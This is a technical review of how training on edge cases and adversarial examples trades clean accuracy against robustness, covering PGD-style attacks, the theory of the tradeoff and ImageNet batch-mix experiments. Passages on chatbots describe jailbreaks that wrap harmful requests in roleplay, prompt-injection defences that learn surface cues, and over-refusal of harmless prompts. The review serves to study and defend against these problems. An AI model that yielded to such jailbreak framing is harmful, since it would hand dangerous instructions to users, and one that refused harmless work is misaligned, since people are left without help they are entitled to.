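# Clean performance and adversarial robustness in training that mixes ordinary, edge and adversarial cases

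## What is being traded, and how the cost is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs on inputs deliberately built to make it fail. Developers usually improve it through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and train it on the resulting inputs. They also train on edge cases, which are naturally difficult, such as a pedestrian half hidden by snow. Either kind of training often makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. For example, an image classifier may mislabel more unaltered photographs, or a chatbot may refuse harmless questions. In some experiments the loss is negligible, and in a few the extra training improves ordinary performance. Much depends on how many examples of each kind the model sees, how much each counts, and when in training they appear.

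### Ordinary inputs, edge cases and adversarial examples

An ordinary or clean input is one that comes from normal use and that nobody has altered to make the model fail. Examples are a sharp photograph of a panda for an image classifier and a request for a bread recipe for a chatbot.

An edge case is a rare or difficult input that occurs naturally. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines it for self-driving cars as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. The situation must come up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. Some engineers reserve the term for a single extreme condition, such as very poor visibility, and use "corner case" when several normal conditions combine badly (moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic, sudden braking), but much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably. *Natural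 Adversarial Examples* (2019) supplies edge cases for image classifiers. Despite the title, these are unaltered photographs, selected by removing those that were simple to classify and keeping those that fool many models. For chatbots, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that shares its wording with a threat.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or searched for to make a model fail. The best-known one, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. People cannot see the pattern, but it changes the classifier's label to "gibbon". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how such a small change can matter. The attacker chooses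 the direction of change separately for each pixel so that every change pushes the model's output the same way, and the effects add up over many thousands of pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

The chatbot counterpart is the jailbreak, which *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes as a harmful request wrapped in framing such as roleplay or a hypothetical scenario. For example, a user who wants instructions for a weapon might ask for them as a chemist's lines in a play. A jailbreak may change the wording completely, whereas the panda's pixels barely change, but in both attacks the right response stays the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about malicious software, which the attacker may alter a great deal as long as it still does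 its damage.

### The training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the output is wrong. For inputs x with correct answers y, the standard objective is to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L(\theta, x, y)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

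$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here δ is the change to the input and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any one pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Each example still counts equally, but the model is now scored on the permitted version it handles worst.

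An attacker can always leave an example unchanged, so the worst-case loss on it is never lower than the ordinary loss. A model with zero worst-case loss would therefore have zero ordinary loss too. In real models, though, the worst-case loss stays well above zero, and the parameters that minimize it are not necessarily the ones that minimize the ordinary loss.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers search for it, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to lower the loss, whereas PGD holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It pulls any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that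 limit (the "projection"), recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. It may also restart from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss. The model then takes one training step on that image, and the search starts again because the parameters have changed.

Each search step requires another pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, avoids most of these passes by taking a single large step, but this also makes it a weaker attack. Text is harder to search this way because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. People attacking chatbots instead try different wordings, by hand or with a program.

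A developer who cares about all three kinds of input can minimise a weighted sum:

$$J(\theta) = w_o L_o + w_e L_e + w_a L_a, \qquad w_o + w_e + w_a = 1$$

L_o is the average loss on ordinary inputs, L_e the average loss on edge cases, and L_a the average loss on adversarial examples. Most experiments use only two of these terms. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, gave clean and adversarial images a weight of one half each and did not try other values.

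The weight given to a kind of example in the loss can differ from its share of the data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the two are set separately. Each training update uses a batch of m images, of which k are adversarial, and each adversarial image counts λ times as much as a clean one. The adversarial share of the total weight is then λk / (m − k + λk). With the paper's main settings, 16 adversarial images out of 32 and λ = 0.3, the adversarial half of the batch gets about 23 percent of the weight. Describing a mix as "half adversarial" is therefore ambiguous unless the weighting is also reported.

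The developer also chooses whether hard examples replace ordinary ones or are added to them. In the training run by Kurakin and colleagues, each attacked image replaced its own clean original, so the batch stayed the same size. Adding hard examples keeps every ordinary one but lengthens training. The developer also sets the attack strength, which includes the budget, ε, and the number of search steps. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε at random for each image because they had noticed that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. Finally, the developer decides whether to introduce attacks from the start or after a period of clean training, and whether to present the hardest cases first or last.

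### How hard cases harm ordinary performance

The simplest harm is displacement. If half of a batch is adversarial and the batch does not grow, each update uses half as many clean images. Adversarial examples can also take up model capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so a small network trained for robustness may lose some accuracy on clean images. More ordinary data, longer training or a larger model should reduce this harm.

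They may not relieve a conflict, where the hard cases require a different answer or different evidence. In a chatbot's training data, some examples may answer a question about toxic chemicals while others refuse it. In image classifiers, the conflict is over which features the model relies on. Fine fur texture may be an excellent sign of a cat, but an attacker can alter it with small changes to the image, so adversarial training discourages its use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, describes adversarial training as a filter that removes such useful but fragile features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones. Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is unavoidable.

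Conflict is also visible inside a single training step. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the gradient of the clean loss with the gradient of the adversarial loss. When the two are equal and opposite, weighting them evenly cancels them out and the model stops learning. Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit on the conflict that rises with the square of the budget. This limit alone doesn't show that the conflict itself rises, but the conflict they measured on a simple digit-recognition task followed nearly the same curve.

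Over-generalisation happens when a model learns a rule from the hard cases and applies it too broadly. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a user's message or in a web page that the model reads. If nearly every attack in the training data comes at the end of the prompt, the model can lower its loss by rejecting whatever comes last, without learning to judge intent. Li and colleagues tested for this with prompts that contained two harmless questions. Models with the defence mostly handled the first normally but refused the second far more often. The researchers also compared single words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo", with neutral technical terms of similar length. The position effect was strong in the models they had fine-tuned, while the word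 effect was largest in separate programs that screen prompts before they reach the model.

The same thing happens with jailbreaks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained a small Llama model on jailbreaks that had sometimes worked against it, paired with its own safe replies. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose by about 60 percentage points. The training data lacked harmless prompts with the same surface features as jailbreaks. Adding ordinary prompts, such as requests for bread recipes, would probably do little to lower the refusal rate, because they look nothing like an attack.

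### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring the trade-off requires at least two figures, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack, and it means little unless the researchers also state the attack's budget and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues ask for both figures because a defence that damages performance on the original task may not be worth having where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

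Comparing a model before and after adversarial training is not enough to show how much the adversarial examples reduce clean performance, because further training on any examples can shift behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a control, fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of plain harmless prompts. The control model's refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts also rose, but by only a small fraction of the increase seen with jailbreak data, so the jailbreak data caused most of the change. When hard examples are added to ordinary ones, the control run must be longer to match the total amount of training. A control can also isolate a narrower cause. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the networks stayed vulnerable, so the benefit of adversarial training came from searching for bad inputs rather than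 from disturbing the pixels.

The attack used for testing has to be strong. Any particular attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better one might succeed where it failed. That bound can be very loose. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network trained on one-step attacks can suddenly appear almost immune to them while its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Clean accuracy does not drop, so a researcher who tested only with the training attack would report robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the training attack for testing, and recommend an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts to it. A common standard for images is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. One of them uses no gradients, so it still works on models whose misleading gradients cause the other three to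 fail. When *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applied AutoAttack to published defences, most were less robust than their developers had reported.

One pair of accuracies, even if reliable, cannot settle which method is better. If one method scores higher on clean images and another scores higher under attack, they may differ only in how they balance the two goals, and changing the weight might turn one into the other. A better comparison is to train each method at several weights and plot the best clean accuracy it reaches at each level of robustness. If one method's tradeoff curve lies above the other's throughout, that method is better for that model and dataset. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much robustness the user needs. A different kind of curve shows how one finished model performs as the attack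 grows stronger. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) samples this curve at four attack budgets. This avoids judging a model at a single convenient ε, but it does not replace the tradeoff curve.

### Attack success and over-refusal in chatbots

A chatbot's replies have no single correct label, so researchers use other measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that draw the forbidden behaviour from the model, and lower is better. The rate depends on who judges success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical replies to eight automated judges and got different rates. In one example, the model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a person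 might see no harm in it. The rate also depends on the cutoff, such as whether a score of 3 out of 5 counts as success. Two of the judges ranked two models in opposite order of vulnerability. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for a tradeoff curve unless the papers use the same judge and cutoff.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also has to be measured. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures it as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or in part. Neither rate is a substitute for the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. This doesn't rule out a tradeoff within each model, because the models differed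 in much besides their safety training, and those differences could easily hide it.

The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of judge. *XSTest* (2023) is a hand-written test set for what its developers call exaggerated safety. Its safe prompts are worded like unsafe requests but ask for nothing harmful. Standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding contain few such prompts. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences almost never refused questions from the standard tests, yet both refused clearly more of the XSTest prompts than the undefended model did.

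## Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

Adversarially trained image classifiers still tend to be less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it was 8.5 points at a budget of 4/255. Only two robust models beat their baselines, each by about 0.4 points, and neither is strong evidence that the loss of clean accuracy can be avoided. One was compared with a substitute baseline because Bunzel found no published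 figure for its exact architecture. The other was an ImageNet model, and Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from original training recipes, some of which have since been improved.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of clean accuracy. The loss may be inherent in the task, in which case no mix of clean and adversarial examples can remove it. The networks may be too simple to be both accurate and robust. Or the training sets may be too small, in which case more examples should help.

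### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues invented a task in which the loss is provably unavoidable. Inputs belong to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and each has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The weak features are random numbers with variance 1 whose mean is shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. Suppose the reliable feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, and there are d = 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is right about 51 percent of the time. If it averages all 10,000, most of the noise cancels and it is right about 99.9 percent of the time. The reliable feature alone gives 95 percent, so ordinary training favours the weak ones.

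An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that much towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong class as strongly as it previously pointed to the right one, so the averaging classifier is right only about 0.1 percent of the time. The same budget hardly affects the reliable feature, because its two values are 2 apart.

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier, not just the averaging one. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η

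$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy has at most 76 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy the limit is also 95 percent, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches that limit.

The proof uses inputs whose reliable feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. In ordinary data these make up 5 percent of cases, and the weak features are right. Under attack they make up 95 percent of cases, and the reliable feature is right. The attacker imitates ordinary data exactly, so no classifier can distinguish the two situations. A classifier with a total clean error of 1 percent can follow the reliable feature on at most a fifth of the conflicting inputs, so under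 attack it is right in at most a fifth of 95 percent of cases, or 19 percent.

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. But the argument requires a strong attacker. If the attacker's budget were half of η instead of twice η, the averaging classifier would keep about 93 percent robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training loses accuracy on real images only because it leaves out clean images. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had 92.2 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent under attack at 8/255. Training only on adversarial images gave 79.6 percent clean and 41.9 percent robust accuracy, while half-clean, half-adversarial batches gave 84.7 and 37.6 percent. Adding clean images back raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by more than 4, but clean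 accuracy was still 7.5 points below the ordinary network's.

### How far apart real images are

Real photographs may not resemble this invented task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between images from different classes on the same scale as the attack budget, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Distance between the closest two training images with different labels |
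|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad animal classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot bring an image as close to another class as it is to its own.

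Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that r-separated data have a classifier with perfect accuracy, even against attacks of size r. The proof constructs one, using a function for each class i:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest member of class } i}{r}$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest value. Suppose all possible CIFAR-10 images were as well separated as the training images. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 could then move an image at most 0.031 from its own class, and it would still be at least 0.181 from every other class. The functions are also locally Lipschitz, so near the data, the output changes by at most 1/r times the change in the pixels.

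By contrast, the classes overlap in the task Tsipras and colleagues use, because the weak features can take any value in either class and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurements by Yang and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theorem concerns every image that could occur and, as they acknowledge, they could measure only the images in the datasets. When inputs have many features, a finite sample can look well separated even if the classes overlap. For example, in a sample of 50,000 points from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two points from opposite classes would differ by more than 4 on some feature, while the perturbation budget is 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that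 task is both highly accurate and robust.

Even if a good classifier exists, training may not find it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat and every possible truck, and a training set contains only some of them. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, its output became much smoother, with an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 26 instead of 426. The network classified 99.8 percent of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5 percent of the clean test images, compared with 93.8 percent for an ordinary network. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93 percent on training images and 43.5 percent on test images.

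The network had therefore become robust on its training images, but that robustness did not carry over well to new ones. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard method that switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training from 10.3 to 8.7 points, with almost no change in robust accuracy. On SVHN, the gap fell from 4.2 to 3.6 points, and robust accuracy rose by nearly 4 points. So part of the loss of clean accuracy in these experiments came from the training method.

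### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people recognise most images correctly and do not notice tiny pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, which may be lower than that of the best ordinary network.

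Nakkiran suggests that robust classifiers exist but must be more complex than the ones in use. In one example, an input has n features, each of which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can predict the label from the sum of the features. With n = 100,000, the sum favours the correct class by 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, which is enough to make the classifier misclassify almost every input.

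A slightly more complex classifier resists the attack by rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them. If the attacker lowers a feature from +1 to 0.5, it rounds back to +1, so the attack has no effect. Rounding would not work in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the weak features there vary continuously and a shifted value looks like an ordinary one.

Linear classifiers cannot round, so they face a tradeoff. One that reads a single feature is right 51 percent of the time, with or without an attack. Reading more features improves clean accuracy but gives the attacker more values to shift. For linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

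$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ. As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100 percent. The tradeoff exists only because the classifiers are linear.

A robust classifier may need far more computation than rounding. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the input is a string of bits z plus one small number that reveals the correct answer, g(z). An ordinary classifier reads the small number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier must compute g(z) from the bits, and Nakkiran chooses a function g for which this takes time exponential in the length of the string.

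Modern networks are probably not too simple in this sense. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. Prach and Lampert (2024) tested capacity directly in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, using networks whose architecture guarantees that the output never changes faster than the input. These networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with guaranteed robustness, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although much larger training sets would probably require larger networks. Small networks can still be too simple, as Mądry and colleagues found.

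If the simplicity of models causes the loss of clean accuracy, sufficiently flexible models should avoid most of it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a result of this kind for tasks with two classes. They allow any division of the input space, and compare the one that minimises error under attack with the one that minimises clean error (the Bayes classifier). If the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, the robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If the Bayes boundary may have corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. The proof assumes that one class soon becomes clearly more likely than the other as inputs move away from the Bayes boundary.

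The loss of clean accuracy therefore shrinks with the attacker's budget, but it need not be zero at any particular budget. Morris and colleagues bound how far the decision boundary moves, but the loss also depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary. Their result is compatible with that of Tsipras and colleagues, whose attacker has a budget large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's.

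### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues designed a case in which neither overlapping classes nor an overly simple model can explain the loss of clean accuracy. The true rule and the model are both linear, and every training example has the correct answer. Adding another such example can still make the model worse on ordinary inputs.

Each input consists of three numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. The true weights on the first two are 2 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which reveals the third weight but nothing about the other two. Many settings of the weights fit this example, and the training method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets the first two weights to 0 and 0. In ordinary inputs, the first number has a variance of λ₁ = 1 and the second a variance of λ₂ = 10, so a mistake in the second weight costs ten times as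 much. The standard error, which is the average squared mistake on ordinary inputs, is

$$1 \times (0-2)^2 + 10 \times (0-0)^2 = 4$$

Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 2. The first two weights must add up to 2, and the choice with the smallest sum of squares is 1 and 1. The standard error becomes

$$1 \times (1-2)^2 + 10 \times (1-0)^2 = 11$$

The new example moved the first weight closer to the truth, but it also spoiled the second, which had been right by luck. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂, Raghunathan and colleagues give the exact condition for harm:

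$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

In the example, this inequality is 20 > 6. If both variances had been 1, the new example would have lowered the error from 4 to 2.

Their Theorem 1 covers any number of dimensions and extra examples. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly reveal, w the part that stays hidden after all the examples, and Σ the covariance matrix of ordinary inputs. Then

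$$L_{\text{without extra}} - L_{\text{with extra}} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where L is the standard error. The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The second can be negative, because fitting the new examples may push the model the wrong way in directions about which it still knows nothing. In the example, v is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). The benefit is 11 and the second term is 2 × (1 − 10) = −18, for a total of −7, which matches the rise from 4 to 11.

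The theorem also identifies cases in which extra examples cannot raise the error:

- The covariance matrix is the identity, so that mistakes in every direction cost the same.
- The examples together cover every direction. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the example above would reveal all three weights and bring the error to zero.
- There is one extra example, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, which is a direction in which ordinary inputs vary independently of the others.

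In the theorem, the preference for small weights stands in for whatever makes a network's training favour one fit over another. Nobody can specify that influence exactly for a deep network, so the theorem offers a possible mechanism for the loss of clean accuracy on images but does not establish that it is the actual one. The theorem led Raghunathan and colleagues to a remedy, robust self-training, which adds unlabelled inputs.

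The amount of data needed may be enormous. Prach and Lampert prove what they call the "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class tasks with these properties:

- Every task has a classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100 percent clean accuracy.
- No learning method reaches 51 percent robust accuracy on average across the family, where guessing would give 50.

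For n = 50,000 training examples, the construction gives inputs with 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last number is tiny, and its sign indicates the class. An ordinary learner uses the last number and is always right. An attacker can set that number to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2 percent of the combinations, and because the rule has no pattern, the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6 percent.

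This resembles Nakkiran's bit-string example, except that the difficulty here is learning the rule from examples rather than computing it. Real images have patterns, so they probably require far less data than this worst case. Nakkiran cites a theorem by Bubeck and colleagues showing that, under reasonable assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn robustly often grows only polynomially with input size.

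CIFAR-10 contains faint components that behave like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, ordered from the patterns that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. When they removed the first 512, only about 2 percent of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85 percent of test images correctly. Small changes to the pixels can wipe out such faint signals, so a robust network cannot rely on them. Prach and Lampert then kept the 16 strongest components and all the faint ones, leaving out those in between. On these images, ordinary training reached 86 percent test accuracy and robust training only 35 percent. However, the experiment does not show that the classes in CIFAR-10 overlap.

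### Whether more data would remove the cost

The effect of more training data on the loss of clean accuracy depends on what causes the loss. If the cause is too little data, as Raghunathan and colleagues and Prach and Lampert argue, the loss should eventually disappear, though perhaps only with an impractical number of examples. If models are too simple, the loss should remain until developers use more complex ones. If the classes overlap in a way that an attacker can exploit, it should remain regardless of the model or the amount of data.

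*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a new example of an unavoidable loss of clean accuracy. The models are simplified transformers that learn each new classification task from labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. In every task, the two classes are overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. If the features vary independently, the best classifier for clean inputs gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is how far the feature leans towards the right class on average and λᵢ is its variance. The best classifier under attack uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the changes the attacker can make. It therefore gives much less weight to weak but consistent features.

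In an example with two features, the first has a lean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a lean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best clean classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first and is right 92 percent of the time. An attacker who can move inputs a distance of 0.51 cuts its accuracy to about 1 percent. The best robust classifier against that attacker gives the second feature only a fifth of the first's weight. It is right 85 percent of the time on clean inputs and 69 percent under attack. More data cannot close the 7-point gap in clean accuracy, because each classifier is already the best possible for its purpose. If all the useful features had the same variance, the two classifiers would be identical, and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

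Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining across many tasks approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks, while standard pretraining generally does not, even with unlimited data. The loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited tasks and examples. Ordinary prediction needs one labelled example to get within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of features.

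In Kumano's tests with more realistic transformers and real photographs, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 77.4 to 67.0 percent, while robust accuracy rose from 27.6 to 52.8 percent. On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, clean accuracy fell from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, which is within the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8 to 62.4 percent. These tests used limited data, so they cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy on photographs is permanent.

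Experiments that vary the size of the training set address this more directly, but their results appear to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful. With few examples, the attacked images serve as useful extra data, because a good digit classifier should ignore small pixel changes anyway.

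Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2020 by Min and colleagues, who found that with a weak attacker, the gap first widens as data increase, then narrows and finally disappears. With an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap never disappears. The perturbations usually allowed are too small to change what a person sees in a photograph, which suggests that the weak-attacker case applies, but Min and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations.

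Prach and Lampert measured how quickly robustness improves with more data by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation the same. For each network, they calculated the share of test images on which they could guarantee a correct answer under any attack within a small budget. Each doubling of the training set raised that share by about 5 percentage points. One of their networks reached 61.7 percent. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 90 percent would take roughly 50 times as many images, and probably more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches its ceiling.

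## ImageNet: how many adversarial images to put in each training batch

For a given dataset and network, a developer can choose how many training images to attack. Kurakin and colleagues were the first to vary this number on a large dataset. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Earlier work on adversarial training had used only small datasets, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

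### Replacing k images out of 32

In each batch of m = 32 images, attacked versions replace k of the clean ones. The loss is

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right)$$

Kurakin and colleagues set the relative weight λ to 0.3. The attack takes a single step towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, y_LL:

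$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

In training, ε varied at random between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with small values more common than large ones. They trained the network with different values of k and tested it with the same one-step attack. The second column below is based on the assumption that they kept λ at 0.3 throughout.

| Adversarial images per batch (k) | Adversarial share of the loss weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
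|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Putting four adversarial images in each batch raised accuracy under attack at ε = 16 by 36 points without measurably lowering clean accuracy. On a test set of 50,000 images, clean-accuracy differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are within sampling error. Increasing the number of adversarial images from 8 to 16 raised accuracy under attack by another 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Beyond 16, clean accuracy fell by a further 1.3 points and robustness hardly changed, so Kurakin and colleagues used 16 in most of their experiments.

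Even with no clean images in the batch, the network lost only 1.9 points of clean accuracy. The random ε probably helped. Under the distribution Kurakin and colleagues used, about one in ten attacked images changed by less than one step on the 255-step scale, so the network still trained on some nearly clean images.

The experiment does not show why clean accuracy fell. A higher k left fewer clean images in each batch, and the runs were not lengthened to compensate. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a network from memorising its training set. This helps on small datasets, where memorisation is the main problem. On ImageNet, even good networks made many errors on the training images, so a further constraint could add more errors than it prevented.

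Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 updates before adding adversarial images. The delay didn't protect clean accuracy, which changed by at most 0.2 points, and the longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points. They still used the 10,000-update delay, which had no clear effect on robustness, because it let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network.

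In a separate comparison, a deeper network did slightly better. Adversarial training lowered the standard network's clean accuracy from 78.4 to 77.6 percent. With two extra blocks of layers, clean accuracy fell from 78.7 to 78.1 percent, and accuracy at ε = 2 was 75.4 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for the standard network. The difference between losing 0.8 points and losing 0.6 is too small to mean much. But the deeper network with adversarial training came within 0.3 points of the standard network's clean accuracy without it, so a developer could recover most of the loss by adding layers.

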